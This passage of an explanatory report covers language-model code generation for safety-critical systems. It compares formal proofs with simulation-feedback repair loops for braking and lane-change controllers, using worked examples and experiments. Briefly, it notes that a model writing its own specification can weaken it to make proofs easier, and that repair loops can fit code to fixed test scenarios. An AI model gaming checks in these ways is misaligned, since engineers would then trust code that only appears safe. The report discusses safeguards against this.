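# Provably correct code from language models for safety-critical systems: simulation feedback, formal proofs and assurance

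## What it means to prove code correct, and how language models came into it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage, such as a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls or a railway's signalling. Software runs most of these systems, and large language models, which are AI systems that generate text from written instructions, can write that software. But nothing in the way the models work guarantees that the code is correct. Engineers have two main ways of gaining confidence in it. They can run the code in a simulator and have the model repair what fails, or they can have the model also write a precise statement of what the code must do and a proof that the code does it, which an independent program checks.

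*Automating Automotive Software Development* (2025) describes a process for developing an automatic emergency braking function, in which GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, did the generation and a conventional template engine helped turn the design into code. The researchers then set up a test in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the car had to stop before hitting a vehicle stopped at a red light on a straight lane in a simulated town. Even if the car stops in this test and in every variation the team thinks of, the engineer who has to approve the function for real cars can still ask how anyone knows it is correct.

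The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He knew that this was a little too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has only finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all. In practice, this works only when the number of possible inputs is small. Two 32-bit sensor readings, one for speed and one for distance, give about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations, which would take almost six centuries to test at a billion per second.

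### Specifications, contracts and proof obligations

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every run of the code, where testing covers only a sample. The proof shows that the code meets its specification, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the code must do. A specification for a single function is called a contract. It has a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the function must then meet.

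A much simplified braking function can serve as an example. A car at speed $v$ that brakes with constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. The precondition might be that the speed and the gap $d$ to the obstacle are not negative, and the postcondition that the function commands full braking whenever $v^2/(2a) \geq d$. Suppose the language model wrote $>$ instead of $\geq$. With $a = 8$ m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs exactly 25 metres to stop, so the inputs $v = 20$ and $d = 25$ satisfy the precondition, but the function fails to brake. An input or sequence of events that breaks the specification is called a counterexample. A thousand random tests would very probably miss this one, but a verifier, meaning any program that checks such claims about code, can find it by solving for inputs that violate the postcondition.

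Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The program below adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n. It is based on an example in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) and is written in Dafny, a verification-aware language, meaning one with contracts and proof checking built in.

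```
method SumTo(n: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The line beginning with "ensures" is the postcondition. To establish it, the verifier has to prove three things about the invariants:

1. They hold on entry. At the start k and total are both 0, and $0 = 0 \cdot 1/2$.
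2. Each pass preserves them. If total equals $k(k+1)/2$ before a pass, then afterwards it equals $k(k+1)/2 + (k+1)$, which is $(k+1)(k+2)/2$, the same formula for the next value of k.
3. They deliver the postcondition on exit. The loop stops when k is no longer less than n. Since k never exceeds n, it must equal n, and the invariant turns into the postcondition.

Each of these is a proof obligation, a logical formula that a person or tool must prove to show that the code meets its specification. The invariant never runs, and a programmer who only wanted the sum would have no reason to write it. *AxDafny* (2026) therefore separates program synthesis, which produces the executable code, from proof synthesis, which produces the invariants, assertions and other annotations that the proof needs.

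### The verifiers, and what each needs from a person

Dafny is an automatic prover built on an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values of numbers, arrays and similar data that make a formula true. As *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) explains, Dafny translates the annotated program into an intermediate language called Boogie, encodes the obligations as logical formulas and passes them to the solver Z3. The solver looks for a case in which an obligation fails. If it shows that none can exist, the obligation is proved. The person writes the contract and the invariants, and often some lemmas (small auxiliary theorems) to help the solver. Providing that help can take most of the effort. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) found that seemingly small changes in a proof's layout could affect solver performance,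 and that obligations that passed one at a time could still fail when Dafny checked the whole file.

With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person writes more of the argument, step by step, and the assistant checks that every step follows. Some of the routine steps are automated. This is slower, but it does not depend on a solver finding the whole argument unaided. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof written in Coq, another proof assistant.

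A model checker, such as the widely used NuSMV, works on a model that lists the states a system can be in and the moves between them. The user supplies the model and a property, for instance that a train's doors never open while it is moving, and the model checker checks every reachable state. If the property fails, the checker reports the sequence of events that led to the failure. No one has to write a proof, but someone has to build the model, and *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) names the expertise and time this takes as the two main obstacles to wider use. The model usually also needs a fixed size. *Foundations of the B Method* notes that a proof can cover a network with any number of nodes, while model checking has to assume a particular number, but that the more general proof requires harder mathematics.

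### Simulators and the hardware ladder

In this field, a simulator is a program that imitates the surroundings of the code under test. At each small time step, it computes the vehicles' positions and speeds, passes them to the controller, applies the controller's steering or braking command, and computes the next step. CARLA models whole towns, while esmini models only an abstract road with vehicles on it, which is enough to test a function's logic early in its design.

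Under European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles, testing is closed-loop when the simulated objects respond to what the system does, and open-loop when the system runs against a recording. The rules also define software-in-the-loop testing, in which the executable code runs on general-purpose computers inside a modelled environment, and hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the final hardware of a vehicle subsystem runs the final software with its inputs and outputs connected to the simulation. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal faults caused by the control unit's processor, timing or connections that might not appear on a desktop computer.

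Language-model studies use the software stage because it is cheap and can run without supervision. *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025), from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology, treats it as a preliminary filter that improves the code before it goes onto hardware and before engineers spend time reviewing it.

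### Driverless trains and qualified code generators

Proving software correct is much older than language models. In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, quoted in the University of Texas at Austin's *Words of wisdom*, Dijkstra argued that "the programmer should let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand", because writing a program first and proving it afterwards only adds to the programmer's burden. This approach became known as correctness by construction.

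The B method, introduced in the late 1980s, put the idea to industrial use. Engineers write an abstract specification in the language of sets and logic, then turn it into code by formal refinement, a series of increasingly concrete steps. Each step has proof obligations to show that it preserves the properties of the previous one. The Paris transport operator RATP promoted the method for line 14 of the metro, which opened in October 1998 without drivers. According to Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, the project took over 110,000 lines of B, which translated into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada, and no bugs were found in validation, on-site testing or service after the proof was complete. Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, the company behind the method's main tool, so this is a supplier's account, though millions of people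 have ridden the system. Leuschel (2024) writes in *Programming in B* that around 100 metro lines use a B-based train-control product from Alstom.

Lecomte and colleagues also give figures for a typical automatic train pilot. This on-board software triggers the emergency brake when a train goes too fast, so it is fairly similar to the car function above. The project generated 23,000 proof obligations. The tool proved 83% of them automatically, and people had to prove the remaining 3,900 or so interactively, which is the most time-consuming task in such a development. The engineers also added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover, and had to prove 15% of those by hand.

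Aviation took a different route, through code generators. Control engineers have long designed in block diagrams, where one block might output the average of the current sensor reading and the previous one. SCADE, a development environment that grew out of the research language Lustre, gives these diagrams an exact mathematical meaning. Its code generator KCG, first released in 1999, turns them into C or Ada. KCG is "qualified" under several safety standards, including DO-178C for aircraft. ANSYS (2017), which develops SCADE, explains that engineers can therefore use the generator without verifying its output. Tool qualification is the process of showing that a tool can be relied on in this way. For KCG, Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet report in *Scade 6* about 50,000 lines of compiler code, a formal definition of the language's static rules of about a hundred pages, a detailed design of more than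 a thousand pages, and a separate team to test the compiler against its specification. They count about a hundred avionics systems at the most demanding safety level that have used SCADE and KCG.

This kind of qualification is based on documentation and testing, and it covers only the translation from diagram to C. If the diagram has the wrong braking threshold, the C code that KCG generates will have it too.

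### Why so few industries used proof

Lecomte and colleagues found that companies adopt formal methods when a standard or a customer requires them, or when the methods speed up a process by an order of magnitude. In the metro industry, RATP was a customer that required them. In other industries, ClearSy heard that firms did not recruit PhDs, or that the mathematics might work for trains, which move in one dimension, but planes fly in three. Lecomte and colleagues say B software stayed mostly in railways because the method eliminates most unit and integration testing, which disrupts the usual development cycle, because engineers must be able to handle abstraction, and because each type of target hardware needs its own code generator.

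Other surveys had largely similar results. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) cites a survey of experts whose top barriers were lack of training, academic tools that nobody maintains professionally, poor fit with the industrial design cycle and a steep learning curve. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018) summarises a questionnaire on 62 industrial projects that pointed to high entry costs and too little automation. *Formal Methods* (2020), a guide for industry, argues however that the methods are not intrinsically costly and that writing a formal specification lowers the cost of development. Both can be true, because a firm must pay for training and tools before it saves anything, and that expense was hard to justify when no regulator or customer insisted on formal methods.

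### What language models changed

Writing code was the first part to become easy. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) lists projects that used OpenAI's GPT models to write C that complies with MISRA, the car industry's coding rules, and one that fine-tuned smaller models such as Code-Llama 7B to produce C through an intermediate control diagram.

Proofs later became much less work to attempt. This matters more here, because writing the invariants, lemmas and proof scripts was what made verification so laborious. Anything generated to support a proof, including specifications and formal models, is called a proof artefact. Wesselink and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 build Dafny verifications of 37 algorithms, mostly on graphs. One was the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, a notoriously intricate procedure for deciding whether a network stays connected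 when any two of its nodes are removed. Many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days. A person reviewed and locked each contract before proof work began and sometimes redirected the strategy, but the model did the detailed proving. The project is good evidence that proofs now take much less work, but weaker evidence about a braking controller that has to run on a small chip, because the algorithms were already published and the project left out memory management and other low-level matters.

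Language models still can't guarantee that the code they write is correct. *Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps* (Du, Wang and Wang, 2025) attributes this to the statistical and opaque way in which models produce code, and recommends a cycle of generating and then verifying. Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 34 papers published between 2022 and April 2026 and found that models generally handled the syntax of formal notations well but struggled with meaning. Many of those papers tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and newer models are better. In one of the reviewed studies, GPT-5 did well at writing syntactically correct formal models from plans in English, while GPT-4o did much worse. But even when a model makes fewer errors, an engineer can't tell from its error rate whether a particular braking function is correct.

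### The repair loop

Nearly all the work on the problem therefore puts the model in a repair loop. The model is given a requirement in ordinary language and writes a first version of the code. A separate program checks the code, and a script turns any failures into text. The model gets that text along with its previous attempt and writes a new version. The loop ends when every check passes or after a set number of rounds.

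In this loop, the verifier analyses the program's text, contract and invariants before the code runs, and returns the obligations it could not prove, sometimes with a counterexample. Simulation follows once the code can run. In the system Nouri and colleagues built, esmini runs the generated controller through a set of traffic scenarios and logs every vehicle's position and speed at each step. The language model could not reliably interpret those tables of numbers, so a script summarises them in sentences, such as one stating that the car collided with the overtaking vehicle after 13.3 seconds at 33.33 metres per second. In this report, simulation-guided refinement means a repair loop that includes a simulator. It has little in common with formal refinement in the B method, where each step comes with a proof.

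Feedback from a prover is also more ambiguous than feedback from a simulator. A collision in the simulator means that the car did something wrong in that scenario, but an unproved obligation may mean that the code is wrong, or that the code is right and the proof lacks an invariant. The model has to work out which before it changes anything. *SkillForge* (2026), which generates verified Dafny programs, has a separate diagnosis step. This step sorts each failure into one of four categories by matching the wording of common error messages, and falls back on a language model for the unclear ones. The repair step then makes only small edits at the place that failed, because rewriting the whole program often introduced new errors while fixing the old ones.

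## What a proof guarantees and what a passed simulation guarantees

The repair loop stops when the code passes its checks, so an engineer can trust the code only as much as the checks. The argument for placing a lot of trust in proofs comes from work on operating systems. Some programs, such as network packet filters, run much faster inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty or malicious program there can damage everything else on the machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and that each program come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel loads the program if the proof is valid, regardless of who wrote it or how.

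### Proof-carrying code

Necula (1997) worked out the idea in detail in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The consumer, who wants to run the code, writes the policy. In the paper's main example, the policy requires the program to read only from valid addresses and to return a value of the right type. The producer supplies the code, the loop invariants and the proof. The consumer then uses the code and the policy to compute the proof obligation, which is the formula that must be proved, and checks that the proof establishes it. Because the consumer computes the formula, the producer can't substitute an easier one.

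The scheme works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Even a naive version of Necula's checker takes only a couple of pages of code. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy, so the consumer needs no digital signature. All the checking happens before the program starts, so the program runs at full speed. Necula's packet filters, written in hand-tuned assembly language, were ten times faster than equivalent filters in an interpreted language designed for safety.

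A language model fits the producer's role well. In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) treat the company running the model as a powerful party that nobody should trust, and the user as a weak one who can at least check a proof. In their prototype, GPT-4 wrote code to add a file name to a fixed folder path. The Python version accepted names containing "../", which let an attacker reach files outside the folder. The Dafny version, which had to satisfy the verifier, ruled those names out on the first attempt. The test covered one small task, and the researchers translated the safety properties into formal preconditions by hand.

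The consumer can ignore the author only if the checker is correct and the code that runs is the code that the proof is about. A small checker is easier to trust. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues describe Lean proofs in Necula's terms, as certificates that a small trusted kernel checks. Dafny users have to trust more code, because the translator into Boogie and the Z3 solver are both large programs. They also have to trust the compiler, because their proofs are about Dafny source, whereas Necula's covered the machine code itself.

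The policy must also be the right one, and the producer must not be able to change it. A language model that writes the code, the proof and the specification can make the task easier by weakening the specification. This is one reason to lock the contracts first, as Wesselink and colleagues did. A missing proof doesn't show that the code is wrong because, as Amrollahi and colleagues point out, some correct programs have no proof within the chosen logic or search budget.

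### A car, an obstacle and a control period

A specification has to include a car's motion to rule out collisions, so a policy about memory is not enough. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) shows how to include motion, using the example of a controller that must stop a car at a stop sign. KeYmaera is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, in which software makes decisions at separate moments while speeds and positions change continuously.

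Take a car at speed $v$, at distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle. It can brake at $b$ or accelerate at $A$. The controller decides at least once every control period $T$, and the car keeps the chosen acceleration until the next decision. To find out when accelerating is safe, suppose that the car accelerates for a whole period and then brakes as hard as it can:

1. During the period it covers $vT + AT^2/2$.
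2. At the end of the period its speed is $v + AT$.
3. From that speed it needs a further $(v + AT)^2/(2b)$ to stop.

The total must not exceed $d$. Expanding the square and collecting terms gives the safe condition:

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{AT^2}{2} + Tv\right) \leq d$$

With $v = 20$ m/s (72 km/h), $b = 5$ m/s², $A = 2$ m/s² and $T = 0.5$ s, the first term is 40 metres and the second is $1.4 \times 10.25 = 14.35$ metres. The car may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 54.35 metres away.

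Suppose a language model writes the guard, the test that decides whether the car may accelerate, as $v^2/(2b) + Tv \leq d$. This adds the stopping distance to the distance the car covers before the next decision, but leaves out the speed the car gains in the meantime. At 50 metres the guard allows acceleration. Half a second later the car is doing 21 m/s with 39.75 metres left. It needs 44.1 metres to stop, 4.35 metres more than it has, so it hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h.

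To prove the controller safe, the prover needs a loop invariant, because the car and the controller go round the same cycle indefinitely. A natural choice is $v^2/(2b) \leq d$, which means that the car can still stop in time. Braking preserves it: the gap shrinks at rate $v$, and so does the stopping distance. For the accelerating branch, the prover solves the equations of motion and is left with a formula in ordinary arithmetic. With the wrong guard, the formula is

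$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + Tv \leq d \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{AT^2}{2} + Tv\right) \leq d$$

This is false, and $v = 20$, $d = 50$ is a counterexample. With the correct guard, the two sides of the arrow are identical, so the formula holds for every speed, distance, braking rate and control period. (A decision that comes early does no harm, because the distance needed only grows with the time spent accelerating.)

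A failed proof can also help repair a controller. Quesel and colleagues gave KeYmaera a controller with no guard, and it produced a counterexample in which the car was 23 metres before the stop sign and travelling at 986 metres per second. The model allowed this speed, although no car can reach it. The failed proof also left an unproved formula that, after some rearrangement, was almost exactly the missing guard for a controller that can react instantly. A language model can do more with this formula than with a report of a collision.

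The proof doesn't have to cover all the driving code. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) proves the safety of a small controller that checks the acceleration requested by the main driving function. The proof holds whatever the main function requests. A language model could therefore write a complicated driving function without a proof, and the guarantee against hitting an obstacle would depend on the controller's few lines of code, which can override that function.

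### The same mistake in a simulator

In a simulator, the wrong guard causes a collision only if the car is in the wrong place when the controller last decides to accelerate. Suppose the speed at that moment is 20 m/s. The car can't be closer than 50 metres, because the guard would then forbid acceleration. It can't be 64.85 metres away or more, because the guard would allow acceleration again half a second later, so this decision wouldn't be the last. The car is therefore somewhere in a 14.85-metre range, and it crashes only if it is in the nearest 4.35 metres. If every position in the range is equally likely, 29% of runs end in a collision, and seven independent runs all pass about 9% of the time.

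Nine runs would bring the chance of missing this fault below 5%, so it is fairly easy to catch, but a smaller fault would be harder. If the guard left out only the term $AT^2/2$, it would allow acceleration at 54 metres and the car would overrun by at most 35 centimetres. About 2.3% of runs would end in a collision, so seven runs would all pass 85% of the time, and a tester would need 128 runs to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. The prover would reject both guards because each leaves it with a false formula.

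Amrollahi and colleagues give the general rule that if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs triggers a fault, $k$ independent random tests all miss it with probability $(1 - \varepsilon)^k$. If one input in 10,000 triggers the fault, a thousand tests all miss it about 90% of the time. One of their examples is a binary search function in Java's standard library, which for nearly ten years contained an addition that overflowed on very large arrays, larger than any the tests had used.

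Good testers choose their runs deliberately. If they suspected the guard was wrong, they would place the car exactly at its threshold and find the fault in a single run. But knowing to test the threshold, and knowing that stopping from 50 metres is impossible, requires most of the derivation above.

### A correct proof and a wet road

The proof of the correct guard assumes that the car can always brake at 5 m/s². On a wet road it might manage only 4 m/s², but the guard still allows acceleration at 54.35 metres. Half a second later the car has 44.1 metres left and needs 55.1 to stop, so it overruns by about 11 metres and hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h. This is a worse outcome than with the wrong guard on a dry road. The proof contains no error, but it does not cover braking weaker than 5 m/s².

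An engineer can prove the controller safe under weaker assumptions, but the car then needs more room. Quesel and colleagues add a factor for road conditions that reduces both braking and acceleration. If the factor is 0.8, the car in this example may accelerate only when it has at least 64.28 metres of room. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) lets the obstacle approach at up to a speed $V$. Stopping takes $v/b$ seconds, so the robot needs an extra $Vv/b$ of room. For this car, an obstacle approaching at 10 m/s would double the room needed from 40 metres to 80. Some assumption always has to remain. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) observe in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* that no controller can avoid an obstacle if it may appear directly in front of a moving car.

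Selvaraj and colleagues, from Chalmers and the driving-software company Zenseact, also show that a faulty controller can be proved safe under a sensible-looking assumption. Their controller checked only that the car wouldn't reach the obstacle within the next control period, not that it had enough distance to stop. They still proved it safe in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. In their model, the obstacle got a new position in every cycle, which they assumed always left the car enough room to stop. In one case the controller brought the car to within 10 centimetres of the obstacle when it needed more than half a metre to stop. The assumption ruled out the obstacle staying where it was, so in the model it had to move out of the way.

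The remedy was to require an invariant strong enough that the obstacle could always stay where it was. Under that requirement, the faulty controller failed and a corrected one, with the guard derived above, passed. In a second faulty model, the assumptions were so strong that the car stopped in time whatever the controller did. To detect this problem, Selvaraj and colleagues suggest deleting the controller from the model and trying the proof again, because a proof that still succeeds does not depend on the controller.

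The program also differs from the model. The logic treats speed and distance as exact real numbers, but the car's processor rounds them, and there may be other differences. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) therefore combines a proof in the same logic with monitoring of the program as it runs to verify a controller from the Autoware self-driving software.

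### How much a series of passes shows

Suppose a fixed piece of code passes $n$ independent runs, drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in use. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of those conditions, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1 - p)^n$. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. This leaves $p \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ for large $n$.

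Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that the exact bound is not hard to compute either. For seven runs, it is about 35%, while the rule of three gives 43%. Seven clean runs therefore can't rule out the wrong guard, which fails 29% of the time.

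Safety-critical systems need failure rates that are lower by many orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, cite targets of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ for the probability of failure on a mission of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one failure in $10^9$ hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the average time to the first failure to 114 years.

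Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. The general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Cheap computing weakens this argument somewhat. Ten thousand simulators, each running at a hundred times real speed, would get through three billion hours in about four months. But the resulting failure rate in simulated traffic would apply to real roads only if the simulator reproduced very rare events about as often as they really happen, and nobody could confirm that without the road hours the simulator was supposed to save.

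Another way around the problem would be to have a language model write three versions of the controller and take a majority vote of their outputs. Butler and Finelli put the chance of a wrong vote at about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ if each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent. They also report that Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Three versions from the same language model would probably share at least as many mistakes as those did.

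A proof doesn't give a failure rate either. Butler and Finelli accept that no experiment can show whether formal verification produces ultra-reliable systems. The proof removes one source of failure, errors in the controller's logic, and leaves others, such as slippery roads, worn brakes and faulty sensors. Engineers can at least measure some of those directly, without knowing anything about the code.

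### Repairing code against the same scenarios

The $3/n$ bound assumes that the code was finished before anyone drew the test runs, which isn't true in a repair loop. When Nouri and colleagues' system stops with a full set of passes, it has selected the code for passing those predefined test cases. Code that handles only those cases would end the loop just as generally safe code would, so the tester can't use the 35% bound.

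The braking example shows how this can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose that every scenario has the car at 20 m/s. Some runs collide, the feedback reports overruns of up to 4.35 metres, and the language model adds a fixed margin of 5 metres to the faulty guard. The new code passes at 20 m/s from every starting position. But the original guard was short by $0.2v + 0.35$ metres, which grows with speed. Above about 23 m/s (84 km/h) the car can collide again, and at 30 m/s it can overrun by 1.35 metres. Quesel and colleagues warn against this repair because no constant margin is large enough in general.

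Amrollahi and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, about a third of the solutions that had passed before now failed. That figure mainly shows how little the original tests covered, but a repair loop can satisfy tests like these without fixing the underlying fault.

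Fresh scenarios in every round would help, but not enough to reach the targets above. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed its first six bugs. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. The last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

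A more modest precaution is to keep some scenarios out of the loop and run them once at the end. If the code fails and goes back for repair, the team needs a new set, since the old one has now influenced the code. Repeated attempts don't weaken a proof in this way. If a sound checker accepts the loop's hundredth attempt, the guarantee is as strong as if it had accepted the first, provided that the specification stayed the same throughout.

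### Wrong assumptions and wrong requirements

A simulator with realistic tyres and rain could reveal the 11-metre overrun on a wet road even if nobody on the team had thought about braking at 4 m/s². The prover couldn't, because the proof assumes that cars brake at 5 m/s². The simulator can reveal this error only if its assumptions differ from the proof's. One that also brakes every car at 5 m/s² will miss the overrun too. A simulator as abstract as esmini is less likely to expose a mistake about friction.

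Requirements can be wrong too. Writing them formally exposes some mistakes, and Quesel and colleagues count this among the main benefits of formal verification. But a proof shows only that the controller meets the requirement as written. The requirement in the braking example forbids only hitting the obstacle ahead, and the model contains no other traffic, so a controller that brakes at full force at random moments would be proved correct. In a simulation with a second car following close behind, the fault would soon cause a rear-end collision.

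Nouri and colleagues intend their system mainly for this kind of discovery early in design, when engineers can watch the generated code drive and notice contradictions or ambiguities in the written description of the function. The function in their case study avoids collisions by changing lanes, and two of its safety requirements are to avoid collisions and to stay on the drivable area. A car that changed lanes for no reason on an empty road would satisfy both, so a third requirement forbids unintended lane changes unless a collision with the vehicle in front is imminent.

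## Experiments that repair code from simulation results

Nouri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a function that takes over and changes lanes when braking can no longer prevent a collision, because the brakes have failed or the gap is too short. They chose this function over emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, because public code for those two is plentiful. GPT-4 might have seen a finished solution to either one in its training data, in which case the experiment would have tested recall.

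Seven scenarios tested the function's three safety requirements (no collisions, no leaving the drivable area, no needless lane changes):

| Scenario | What happens | What the controller must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | At 120, 80 and 40 km/h, another car overtakes, cuts in and brakes at once | Change lanes |
| 4 | The same at 108 km/h, with a stationary car further ahead in the left lane | Change lanes and avoid both cars |
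| 5 | The same at 108 km/h, with a car that draws level on the left and stays there | Avoid both cars |
| 6 | The road is empty | Stay in lane |
| 7 | A vehicle passes in the opposite direction | Stay in lane |

The first three scenarios leave very little time to react. When the other car starts to brake, it is 0.4 seconds ahead, or about 13 metres at 120 km/h. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping allows a skilled human driver 0.75 seconds to react. Nouri and colleagues also kept the controlled car at constant speed, so it could not brake to avoid a collision.

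### From a written description to a tested controller

The process had four steps:

1. An engineer supplies a description of the function in ordinary language, the scenario files and the pass criteria. The description told GPT-4, for example, to prefer the left lane, and explained what time to collision means.
2. A script combines the description with instructions for using the simulator, such as how to read the other vehicles' speeds and which command changes lanes. GPT-4 replies with a controller in Python.
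3. The simulator, esmini, runs the controller in every scenario. A second script checks the logs against the pass criteria and puts the results into plain sentences, because GPT-4 could not read the raw tables reliably.
4. GPT-4 receives the failed code, the report and a description of the scenarios, and returns a corrected version, which goes through the same tests.

The process can then restart with a new draft, written without the earlier feedback. A restart may produce a better strategy, and a correction may break code that used to work, so a script compares each version with the best one so far and keeps the better of the two.

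Nouri and colleagues ran the process 20 times and collected 40 versions of the code, a first draft and a correction from each run. The best of the first three versions passed six of the seven scenarios, but none passed all seven until version 26, the correction from the thirteenth run, whose first draft had passed four. Six corrections were clearly worse than the drafts they replaced. Three of them did not run, and three stopped with an error in some scenarios. The number of passed scenarios rose by an average of 9.2% across the 14 corrections that ran without errors, and by 37% across the five that improved the code. Each run of the process took less than three minutes, including the simulations.

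These figures don't show that correcting a draft works better than asking for a new one. One first draft and one correction passed all seven scenarios. For adaptive cruise control, which the team tested in the same way, six of 20 first drafts passed everything, and GPT-4 repaired five of the 14 that had failed. At the original success rate of 30%, 14 new drafts would have produced about four successes. The difference of one controller could easily be chance, though Nouri and colleagues count the slightly higher success rate as an advantage of repair.

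The team also tried five open models, and none produced a successful lane-change controller. For adaptive cruise control, Mistral 7B succeeded three times and CodeGemma 7B once, while the larger CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-r1 32B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B never did. CodeLlama failed 26 times to produce code that compiled, CodeGemma 24 times and Mistral 11 times, whereas all of GPT-4's code compiled. Corrections added no successes for any open model. Nouri and colleagues think this is probably because these models could handle only a limited length of text, and a correction prompt has to include the old code and the report as well as the task.

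The experiment used the same seven scenarios to repair the code and to score the final version, and the correction prompt described them to GPT-4. The success of version 26 is therefore weak evidence that it would handle other scenarios. The controller also only has to request a lane change to the left or right, which the esmini simulator then carries out, so the experiment tests the decision to swerve but not whether a real car could change lanes in time at 120 km/h.

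Nouri and colleagues acknowledge that an oversimplified simulator could undermine their results. They reply that the company already uses esmini to develop such functions, and that the loop is meant for early design, where the Python code makes the logic of a description explicit and the tests save reviewers some work. This is a good answer as long as engineers review the code, because a false pass then wastes some of their time. It would not justify putting version 26 in a car, and they don't suggest doing so.

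### Adaptive cruise control with an unpredictable lead car

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a model write adaptive cruise control in C++. Because simulation is slow, they ran faster checks first. Each version had to contain the right function, compile, pass an automated check for common faults and MISRA violations, and pass unit tests, which run the function on chosen inputs. They advise against telling the model exactly how a unit test failed, because it could then write code to fit that test.

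Carmakers are reluctant to send confidential data to outside companies, so Kirchner and Knoll chose Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on their own computer. In three independent runs, it needed an average of 16.3 rounds to pass the first set of checks, including eight rounds for unit tests.

Kirchner and Knoll then ran the code in a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator, where it received distances from simulated cameras and controlled the throttle and brakes. The standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 15622, sets a minimum distance that grows with speed. Kirchner and Knoll added a target distance of 10 metres and a limit of 5 m/s² on both acceleration and braking, except in an emergency. All three controllers mostly stayed between 8 and 12 metres behind the lead car, and their braking stayed within the limit even in emergencies.

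The braking limit keeps the car's movements realistic but doesn't prevent collisions, since a controller that never braked would satisfy it. At 72 km/h, a car travels 10 metres in only half a second, so the result needs further tests before it can be applied to much higher speeds.

Kirchner and Knoll randomised the lead car's behaviour to stop the model from tailoring its code to one scenario. If the lead car always slowed down after 12 seconds, a controller could pass by braking after 12 seconds, whatever the distance. The model could also settle on a safety margin that happens to suit one sequence of speeds, like the fixed 5-metre margin that repaired the braking function only at 20 m/s. A lead car that behaves differently each time will eventually expose both faults. But randomising protects only against fitting the details that vary. If no car ever cuts in during the tests, a controller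 that ignores cars cutting in can still pass.

### How much the feedback helps

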